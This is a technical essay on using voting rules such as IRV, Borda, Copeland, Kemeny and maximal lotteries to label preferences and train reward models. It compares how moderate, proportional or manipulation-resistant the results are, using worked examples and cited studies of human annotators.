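The simplest way to get scores from an IRV count is to reverse the order of elimination. The developer ranks the responses from the last survivor down to the first eliminated, labels every pair by that ranking and fits a reward model in the usual way. On the four-answer slate, IRV eliminates 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.85. The table compares the resulting scores with those from majority labelling, using the same penalty (λ = 0.1) as before.

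| Answer | Distance from median | Reversed elimination order | Majority labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | −2.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.71 | −2.29 |

The most extreme answer comes second and the second most moderate comes last. If the starting model gives all four answers equally often and β = 1, the trained policy gives 0.85 about 16% of the time, compared with under 1% after majority labelling. Exclusion zones restrict only which answer wins, so they don't prevent this.

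Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. In the earlier example with three paraphrases of a moderate answer and a rival at 0.10, IRV eliminated the weakest paraphrase first. The reversed elimination order puts one paraphrase at the top and another at the bottom, below the rival. A reward model that gives similar texts similar scores can't fit those labels.

A better method is to run the count again without the winner to find second place, then again for third place. On the four-answer slate, this gives the order 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.85, the same as majority labelling. It also keeps paraphrases of the winner together. But it can't correct a centre squeeze at the top, because first place still goes to the winner of the original count.

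### Training on the winner alone

A developer could instead record only that the winner beat each of the other answers. On the four-answer slate, with the same penalty, the winner, 0.4, scores about 2.0 and the other three about −0.7 each. The policy then gives 0.4 about 82% of the time and each of the others about 6%.

Over many slates, an answer's score would reflect how often similar answers win. This is the most direct way for an exclusion zone to influence a reward model. If annotators are evenly spread and many of them rank each slate, answers in the outer sixths of the line lose whenever the slate also has an answer in the middle two-thirds, so they get low scores.

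The method needs many annotators to rank each slate. If only one person does, the developer is training on favourites again, which puts 0.85 first on slates like the four-answer one. Even with three annotators per slate and ties broken at random, 0.85 and 0.4 would each win about 34% of the time.

Collecting more slates wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimates of those percentages more precise. Majority labels from three annotators avoid this problem because they favour 0.4 over 0.85 about 68% of the time, so a model that generalises across many such slates still learns the correct order. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, with three to five annotators per pair, would be adequate for majority labelling, but an IRV project with groups that small would mostly reproduce plurality.

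### Voting on whole reward models

IRV could also choose among complete reward models. A developer would train several, perhaps one for each cluster of annotators and one on everyone's comparisons. Each annotator's ballot would rank the models by how well they predict that person's recorded choices.

The winning reward model can already score any response to any prompt, so the elimination count doesn't need to be converted into scores. Pairwise data are sufficient if the dataset identifies annotators and has enough comparisons from each to rank the models reliably. PRISM would produce very noisy ballots, because it had fewer than four comparisons per person in Bose and colleagues' experiment.

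The main drawback is a centre squeeze among the models. If annotators form distinct clusters, the model trained on a person's own cluster will usually predict that person best, and the pooled model, trained on everyone, may come second. The pooled model would then get few first choices and be eliminated early, and a model built for one cluster would win. That could easily make the final system more extreme than the pooled model.

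### A jury that votes on each answer

Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, published in May 2026, instead uses IRV to choose each reply. The language model writes several candidate answers to a user's question, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and the system returns the IRV winner. Every juror can rank every answer, so no ballots are missing. There is also no single reward model to train, but each reply requires several candidates and a vote.

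The method is meant to let an AI system follow changes in society's values without full retraining. Each juror is a low-rank reward model, so the developer can add new jurors by estimating only their weights. The experiment used IRV, which Freedman chose for its independence of clones, along with Copeland, Borda and plurality.

The annotators in the experiment were simulated. Each had weights on six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose the average weights by hand for three periods:

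- **16th century:** 75% traditionalists and 25% reformists
- **20th century:** half traditionalists and half liberals
- **21st century:** 70% progressives and 30% conservatives

Claude Opus 5 wrote eight answers to each of six calibration questions, on topics such as blasphemy and divorce. Two separate instances of the model rated every answer from −2 to 2 on each of the six concerns. Each simulated annotator compared 20 pairs of answers, and Freedman estimated a juror's weights from those choices. On new questions, the estimated jurors agreed with the annotators' true preferences on 86% to 91% of pairs.

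The vote covered three other questions: whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, whether marriage should be a lifelong union with the husband as head, and whether the state should punish people accused of witchcraft. Each question had ten answers, written to cover a specified range of positions and including deliberate near-duplicates. Each period had its own type of jury, and a mixed type had equal numbers from all three periods. Freedman drew 200 juries of 30 for each type and recorded each rule's most frequent winner.

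That gives 12 combinations of question and jury. IRV and plurality had the same most frequent winner in all 12, while IRV differed from Copeland in three and from Borda in four. All four rules agreed in seven of the nine single-period cases, but in only one of the three mixed cases. Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from different groups. But diversity can't be the whole explanation, because the 20th-century jurors' rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.08 or 0.09 on average) and the rules still agreed on all three questions.

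The near-duplicates were a weak test of IRV's main advantage over plurality. On the women's rights question, the slate had three versions of an answer saying that God intended men to rule. Two had identical ratings, and the third differed only by scoring higher on loyalty. Every juror who valued loyalty therefore ranked the third above the other two, so the three hardly split the vote.

Freedman did not measure how extreme the winners were, but the published ratings allow a rough comparison. The table covers the four cases where IRV and Borda disagreed. It shows each winner's distance from the centre, defined as the average rating of the ten answers on the slate.

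| Question | Jury | IRV winner | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rights | Mixed | 2.59 | 2.05 |
| Marriage | 21st century | 2.85 | 2.73 |
| Marriage | Mixed | 3.32 | 2.11 |
| Witchcraft | 21st century | 3.61 | 2.36 |

The IRV winner is further from the centre in all four cases. The same is true if the centre is a rating of zero on every concern. Copeland picks the same winner as IRV for marriage with the 21st-century jury, and the same winner as Borda in the other three cases.

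The result for women's rights looks like a centre squeeze. The mixed jury usually chose the answer that God set men over women under IRV, but under Borda and Copeland it usually chose an answer that would extend the vote in orderly steps to women who had worked for the war effort. With each group's average weights, progressives rank a demand for identical rights first, 20th-century liberals rank the war-work answer first, and traditionalists from both earlier periods rank the religious answer first. Progressives prefer the war-work answer to the religious one, and traditionalists prefer it to identical rights. The war-work answer can therefore do well head to head but have too few first choices to survive an IRV count.

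Four hand-built cases are weak evidence about real annotators, and Freedman says the experiment is too small to show in general when the voting rule matters. These jurors also have no ideal point. A juror who values authority always wants more of it, so a strongly worded answer can be everyone's favourite. An answer's distance from the centre of the slate therefore doesn't show how far it is from what the jurors want.

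The jury's winners also varied from draw to draw. On marriage, the most frequent IRV winner with mixed juries won only 41% of the draws, compared with 70% for Borda's most frequent winner and 80% for Copeland's. A system that drew a new jury for each reply could therefore give different answers to the same question.

### Ranked voting among a model's own answers

Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, used IRV to make a language model's answers more accurate. A common way to get a more reliable answer from a model is to ask the same question several times and take the most frequent reply. Wang et al. instead asked the model to rank possible answers each time, collected eight rankings per question and counted them by IRV, Borda or mean reciprocal rank, which gives an answer 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and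 so on.

The table gives the average accuracy of three small models on six sets of questions, covering subjects such as science, algebra and dates.

| Model | Most frequent single answer | IRV | Borda | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 62.5% | 65.2% | 64.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.1% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 54.6% | 53.9% | 54.3% |

The three ranked rules differ by little more than one percentage point. Some of their lead over choosing the most frequent answer may come from asking the model to consider every option before it replies. These questions have correct answers and the voters are repeated samples from one model, so the results don't show whether a voting rule makes a reward model less extreme. They suggest that when voters disagree mostly because of mistakes, collecting rankings matters more than the choice of ranked rule.

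### Loss functions that imitate a voting rule

A developer who wants something other than the Borda order could change the training loss instead of the labels. An and colleagues designed two new losses, one based on Copeland and one on the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the annotators' pairwise preferences. Let Δ be the score of the first response minus that of the second, and let v be 1 if an annotator prefers the first and −1 otherwise. The losses for one comparison are

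soft Copeland: −v × tanh(k(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2)Δ²

soft Kemeny: σ(−vΔ/τ)

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and k and τ control how sharply the loss changes when the two responses swap places. The ordinary loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a preference that an annotator rejects. In the new losses, the part that depends on the annotator's choice levels off, so each comparison counts more like a single vote.

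An and colleagues tested the losses on invented preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate score for each option. The preferences included clear orders, near-ties and majority cycles. The ordinary loss failed to find the Copeland winner in the cyclic and near-tied cases, and its rankings were far from the Kemeny ranking in every case. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when majorities were stable. When the comparisons came from groups with different preferences, soft Kemeny always ranked the Condorcet winner first. The experiments did not train a language model or use real annotators.

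The soft Copeland and soft Kemeny losses favour the same ranking when the curves are very sharp and the penalty is very small. In that limit, if a share p of annotators prefers the first response in a pair, the average soft Copeland loss for the pair approaches −(2p − 1) if the first response scores higher and 2p − 1 if it scores lower. The average soft Kemeny loss approaches 1 − p and p in the same two cases. For each loss, the difference between the two cases is proportional to 2p − 1, so the Kemeny ranking minimises both.

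If answers lie on a line and annotators prefer those nearer their own position, the Kemeny ranking runs from most moderate to most extreme, as the ranking from majority labelling does. Unlike majority labelling, these losses don't require several judgments of the same pair, as long as the model learns the overall preference shares from many similar comparisons. Using them could be a cheaper way to get a moderate reward model than collecting the rankings IRV needs.

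An and colleagues compare eight training objectives, none of which corresponds to IRV. A loss that adds up terms for separate pairs can't correspond to IRV, because it depends only on the pairwise percentages, and the IRV winner can change while those stay the same. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes research that trains neural networks to act as voting rules. Such a network might learn to imitate IRV, but it would still need rankings. A developer who runs the IRV count before training can train on the resulting labels with the usual loss.

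### When a reward model cannot fit its labels

The scores in the tables so far are not subject to the limits that a real reward model's parameters put on its rankings. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple reward model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that training such a model with the usual loss, or with many similar ones, can make it score one response above another that every annotator prefers.

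The next example adapts their proof. It has six responses, each with two features. Of 100 annotators, 60 rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and 40 rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Each ranking has a pair of feature weights that reproduces it exactly, such as 0.25 and 1 for the larger group's ranking and −1 and 0 for the smaller group's.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
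| a | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.51 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, yet c gets the higher reward because c′ has less of the feature with the larger weight. The best-fitting weights are about 0.22 and 0.09. They depend mainly on the comparisons between the a, b and c pairs, where the features differ most, and the small difference between c and c′ has little influence on the fit.

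Halpern and colleagues report that others have extended this result to more flexible reward models. The linear version is also a simplification because developers often train the features along with the weights.

Ge and colleagues proved that training on majority labels recovers the majority's ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. But this training, like any rule that uses only the direction of each majority, can still violate a unanimous preference in this linear setting. Their own method considers the responses that some set of weights can put first and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. It fills each later place in the same way and never reverses a unanimous preference.

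The same restriction can prevent a moderate response from ranking first. In another example from Ge and colleagues, the moderate response has a value of 1/4 on each of three features, and six others have 1 or −1 on a single feature and 0 on the rest. Three annotators each care mainly about a different feature and rank the moderate response second. It beats every other response by at least two votes to one, but no set of weights can put it first. Its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, and one of the other responses always has a higher reward, equal to the largest absolute value among the weights.

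IRV has an advantage here, but it doesn't help moderation. Its winner is always at least one annotator's first choice, because the count removes every response with no first choices before it removes any other. If there is a set of weights for each annotator that reproduces their ranking, then the weights for an annotator who ranked the IRV winner first also put it first on that slate. The central response in the example has no first choices, so IRV eliminates it early and picks a response that the reward model can rank first. A single set of weights may still be unable to fit the winners of many slates at once.

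A reward model therefore needs suitable features before it can learn from any labels to score moderate answers highest. If its only feature is an answer's position on a line, it always gives the highest score to an answer at one end, whatever rule produced the labels. If the square of the position is added as a second feature, it can give the highest score to an answer in the middle.

### How policy training enlarges small gaps

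Halpern and colleagues warn that when β is large, even a small reward gap can shift a lot of probability, because optimal training multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(β × the gap).

On the earlier slate with answers at 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9, pooled training ranked 0.6 above the more moderate 0.45, but the reward gap between them was only about 0.035. On the four-answer slate, training on the reversed elimination order gave a gap of 1.58 between 0.4 and 0.85. For each gap, the table shows the higher-scoring answer's share of the two answers' combined probability, if both started out equally likely.

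| β | Gap of 0.035 (pooled training) | Gap of 1.58 (elimination order) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 83% |
| 10 | 59% | More than 99.99% |
| 100 | 97% | More than 99.99% |

With strong optimisation, the policy almost always chooses the response that annotators preferred, even if they were nearly tied. Pooled training starts with a small reward gap when opinions are closely divided, so a moderate β preserves some of the division. Labels taken from an IRV count record the winner but not the margin, so they are the same whether 501 or 900 of 1,000 annotators prefer the winner to the runner-up in the last round. The margin is therefore lost before policy training begins, and a developer who wants to treat close contests more cautiously would have to keep the vote shares separately.

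## Whether a reward model should be moderate, and other ways to handle disagreement

Suppose 60% of annotators are at 0 on a line and the other 40% are at 1. A slate has answers at 0, 0.5 and 1, and everyone ranks the middle one second. Plurality, IRV and majority labelling all choose the answer at 0, because a majority ranks it first. Pooled training also chooses it, because the three answers have Borda scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. The median annotator is at 0, so no answer could be less extreme by the measure used so far, even though 40% of annotators like this answer least.

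Whether the middle answer would be better depends on how much annotators like it, which these rankings don't show. Suppose each annotator assigns a value of 1 to the answer at their own pole, 0 to the answer at the opposite pole and v to the middle answer. The average value of the answer at position 0 is then 0.6, and the middle answer's is v. If value falls in proportion to distance, v is 0.5 and the answer at position 0 is better on average. If value falls with the square of distance, v is 0.75 and the middle answer is better. A "moderate" answer can therefore mean one close to the median annotator or one that both sides can accept, and an argument for one may not support the other.

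### The case for moderation

One argument for a moderate reward model is that a single model may have to serve everyone. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant. A group that disagrees strongly can split up, but a country whose government wants one AI system for all its citizens can't easily do the same. They also expect people to accept a system more readily if it considers a broad range of views. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, which can answer different users differently.

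A broadly acceptable answer also limits the harm to any one group. Halpern and colleagues imagine one response worth 2 to every annotator and another worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but egalitarian measures favour the first response. Nash welfare, for example, multiplies everyone's values together, which for two people gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. This argument also supports compromise more than the median. In the 60/40 population, Nash welfare favours the middle answer whenever v is above 0, because the answer at the median is worth nothing to 40% of the annotators.

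Moderation might also stop a small bloc from setting the outcome. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, one labeler who misreports can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safeguard that still gives every group some weight but limits how far a group can increase its influence by misreporting.

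### The case against moderation

The criticism that the Borda rule favors bland compromises is stronger when the prompt asks for a poem than when it asks about a political party, where avoiding strong objections may be worth some dullness. The criticism also applies only if annotators rank the bland answer second. If they find it evasive and rank it last, it won't win under any of these rules.

The median opinion may also be false or unjust. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on "epistemic democracy", which suggests that voting can make answers to factual questions more accurate. Whether it does depends on how accurate the voters are. If 101 people judge a question independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when a shared misconception lowers each person's accuracy to 40%. On moral questions, the median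 depends on whom the developer asks. Three quarters of Freedman's simulated 16th-century jurors were traditionalists, so an answer near their median would be traditionalist.

Conitzer and colleagues mention two possible remedies. A developer could give more weight to experienced evaluators, or treat ethical principles as the voters and rank the responses according to each principle. Someone would still have to choose the experienced evaluators or the principles.

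The objection that minorities may vanish from the result is the hardest to answer in the 60/40 population. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, warn that the usual methods tend to follow the majority and can marginalise minorities. Strong optimisation makes this worse. If all three answers start equally likely, the policy after pooled training gives the answer at 0 about 43% of the time with β = 1 and 93% with β = 10. Conitzer and colleagues argue that fairness may count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question. A compromise answer would partly meet the objection, but the answer nearest the median would not.

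### Taking the median directly

A developer who wants the centre of opinion could use the median rating instead of an election. Conitzer and colleagues give a reason to prefer the median to the average. Suppose three evaluators would honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first evaluator exaggerates by reporting 0, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 that evaluator wanted, but the median stays at 6.

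Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. They assume that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and show how a labeler can exploit a method that maximises the average reward. In one example, labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second. Response a has 1/2 of each feature, while b has 3/4 of the first and none of the second. If both labelers report honestly, a wins with a total value of 1 to b's 0.75. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by reporting a weight of −1, b wins. Labeler 1's true value then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

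Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. Work out the range of weights that each labeler's data leave plausible.
3. Take the median across labelers, separately for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

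With d features, k labelers and n comparisons from each, a labeler can gain at most an amount on the order of √(d/n) by misreporting. The policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and how well the data cover the possible policies. The second term makes the method expensive. To keep it the same size with 100 labelers instead of 10, the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons from each.

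These guarantees also assume that a policy can raise or lower its average amount of each feature independently of the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, a method that never rewards misreporting may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average reward. Such a method must either follow one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two alternatives.

The median also gives the minority nothing in the 60/40 population. If value falls with the square of distance, the reward for an answer at y is −y² for annotators at 0 and, leaving out a constant, −y² + 2y for those at 1. The median weights are those of the majority, so the answer at 0 wins. The average weights give −y² + 0.8y, and the middle answer wins. (The guarantees don't cover this case, because y and y² can't vary independently.)

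With several features, taking the median weight on each can produce a reward model that is indifferent between all responses. This happens if three annotators each value a different feature and nothing else, because the median weight on every feature is then 0.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses such that annotators prefer a response drawn from it to one drawn from any other distribution at least half the time on average. When there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, so in the 60/40 population the lottery always gives the answer at 0.

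The maximal lottery chooses randomly among responses when majorities form a cycle. In the earlier triangle example, with 40%, 35% and 25% of annotators at the corners, p beat r by 50 percentage points, r beat q by 30, and q beat p by 20. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery chooses p 30% of the time, q 50% and r 20%. IRV chose q every time, and pooled training chose p.

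Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a distribution. A second model, trained to predict human preferences, estimates whether people would choose the language model's responses over those of other versions of itself. The goal is a policy that no other policy would beat. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the method approximates a maximal lottery, which they favour because it respects majorities, needs only pairwise comparisons and is unaffected by exact copies of a response. Halpern and colleagues add that near-duplicates can still change the result.

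Kim and colleagues object that the method is too sensitive to small majorities. With two responses, if support for one rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, it goes from never appearing to always appearing. In practice, a penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this change less abrupt, as it does in ordinary training.

So far, the annotators in the 60/40 population have always chosen the answer they value more. If their choices are noisy, pairwise data contain some information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Suppose v is 0.75 and each annotator chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their values for the answers as rewards. The majority slightly prefers the answer at 0 to the middle one (1 against 0.75), while the minority strongly prefers the middle one (0.75 against 0). The middle answer now beats the answer at 0 by 53% to 47%. It also beats the answer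 at 1, so maximal lotteries and pooled training both choose it.

If all the values are ten times as large, the choices become nearly consistent and the answer at 0 wins again. This is why the worst case gets worse as annotators become more consistent. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang about the ratio of the best possible average value to the average value a method achieves. Let η measure how sharply choices depend on differences in value. For large η, the worst-case ratio for pooled training without the penalty grows at least as fast as η and at most as fast as η². For maximal lotteries, the worst-case ratio is about η/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee with one comparison per annotator.

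### Giving groups weight by size

Kim and colleagues want a policy that gives each response roughly as often as annotators rank it first, but they want to train it on pairwise data, which don't reveal first choices. Their method relies on an upper limit. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed its worst head-to-head result. Let u(y) be that result. The policy then gives y with probability

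u(y) / Σ u(z), summing over every response z on the slate

In the 60/40 population, u is 0.6 for the answer at 0 and 0.4 for each of the other two. The policy gives the answer at 0 about 43% of the time and each of the others about 29%.

The middle answer gets 29% even though nobody ranks it first, because pairwise totals don't show how many annotators rank each answer first. The totals would be the same if 40% of annotators ranked the answers 0.5, 1, 0, another 40% ranked them 0, 1, 0.5, and the last 20% ranked them 0, 0.5, 1. In that pool, 40% rank the middle answer first and nobody ranks the answer at 1 first. Kim and colleagues prove that, because of this uncertainty, no method that uses pairwise data can always give every group's favourite more than 2/M of the group's share, where M is the number of responses. With nine responses, that is 22%.

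The method also limits manipulation. A group with a share w of the population can raise its favourite answer's probability to at most (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. But the method doesn't protect the middle answer. If the majority falsely ranks that answer last, its probability falls to 0 and the probability of the answer at 0 rises from 43% to 60%. The majority gains from this whenever v is below 0.6.

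Proportionality conflicts with majority rule because no method can always choose the Condorcet winner and also give every group's favourite some probability. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts the policy gradually from one aim to the other. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the fully proportional policy's choice to a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, and preferred the choice from pooled training 78% of the time. But the proportional policy gave every group's favourite at least 49% of the group's share, while pooled training gave some favourites no chance. They found the same trade-off when they fine-tuned a small language model on simulated colour preferences.

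A developer who knows annotators' first choices can train a policy that represents every group in exact proportion to its size. If all the answers start out equally likely, training on favourites with β = 1 produces a policy that gives the answers at 0 and 1 with probabilities of 60% and 40%. However, training on favourites also put the most extreme answer first in several earlier examples.

### Several answers or several models

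Pluralistic alignment aims to preserve different views instead of merging them. Halpern and colleagues, citing a 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, describe several ways to do this once a developer has reward models for different groups. The system can show users a range of views, write a consensus statement, use the reward model that best matches a user's stated preferences, or pick one at random for each reply. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a voting rule that picks, say, three winners, which the system would present as a list of typical answers.

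The developer may not know which annotators belong to which group. Chidambaram and colleagues start with several copies of a language model and estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to the group that each copy represents. They retrain the copies using these probabilities as weights, then repeat both steps. Finally, they combine the copies into one policy that minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is the value a group loses by not having its own best policy.

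In the 60/40 population, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, this policy always gives the middle answer if v is above 0.5. If v is below 0.5, it gives each pole's answer half the time. Group sizes make no difference, so a 99/1 split would give the same result. This protects minorities, but it also gives a tiny bloc as much influence as everyone else combined.

The table compares the methods on the 60/40 population when v is 0.75, annotators answer without noise, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The last two columns show the average value to each group.

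| Method | Answer at 0 | Middle | Answer at 1 | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV, pooled training, majority labelling, median or maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Population-proportional method | 43% | 29% | 29% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Random choice in proportion to first choices | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Highest average value, or smallest maximum regret | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
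| Matching each user's own view | 60% | 0% | 40% | 1 | 1 |

Random choice and matching produce the same mix of answers, but only matching gives each answer to the people who want it. Even the majority is worse off with random choice than with the middle answer.

Matching looks best by this measure because the measure counts only whether people get the answer they like. Halpern and colleagues say personalised models risk narrowing what users read and reinforcing their existing views. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems for separate groups could divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals might conflict. Matching also can't help when an AI system must produce a single text for everyone, such as a public notice.

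### What one comparison per annotator cannot show

A developer choosing between these outcomes needs to know how strongly annotators hold their preferences and which preferences go together. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) worked out how many comparisons this takes. They too treat values as weighted sums of features, with everyone's weights scaled to the same length. They also assume that the pool of annotators is very large and that the developer can produce pairs of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.

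Under these conditions, one comparison per annotator is enough to find the response with the highest average value. An annotator tends to prefer the response with more of the features they value, so if the developer chooses the differences between responses at random, the average difference between the preferred and rejected responses points in the direction of that annotator's weights. The average over the whole pool points in the direction of the pool's average weights.

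One comparison per annotator can't show how much annotators' values differ. If half the annotators have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every comparison splits 50/50, whatever the weights are. The developer can't tell which issue divides people, so can't choose a response that avoids it. With two comparisons from each person, the developer can see which answers are correlated. If two camps disagree about a single issue, a person's answer to one question about it predicts their answer to the next. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. One comparison per annotator is also enough if annotators report only whether they strongly prefer a response.

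The developer could then use a measure that accounts for inequality. Ge and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple α of the standard deviation from the average value. In the 60/40 population, the answer at 0 would score 0.6 − 0.49α, and the middle answer would score v because everyone values it equally. With α = 0.5, the middle answer wins if v is above about 0.36, compared with 0.6 on average value alone.

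Other researchers reach similar conclusions under different assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice between two responses per person can't identify the mix of preferences, but one choice among three can if the responses vary enough. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove the same for a model in which people's values for different responses follow a joint normal distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) assumes noisy choices and concludes that single comparisons can't identify even the response that is best on average without some information about who the annotators are.

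*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that annotators who must pick one of two responses may have no preference between them, so letting them report a tie would also help.

These results are a reason to collect rankings, but not to count them by IRV. A ranking of three or more responses contains several comparisons by the same person, which single comparisons don't provide. A developer who splits rankings into pairs without recording who made them loses that link. Even a full ranking of one slate doesn't reveal v, since everyone in the 60/40 population ranks the middle answer second whether v is 0.1 or 0.9. The developer would learn more by asking each person about several slates, or by asking how strong each preference is, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer. Two comparisons per person would also cost less to collect than the full rankings that IRV needs, and IRV doesn't use preference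 strength.
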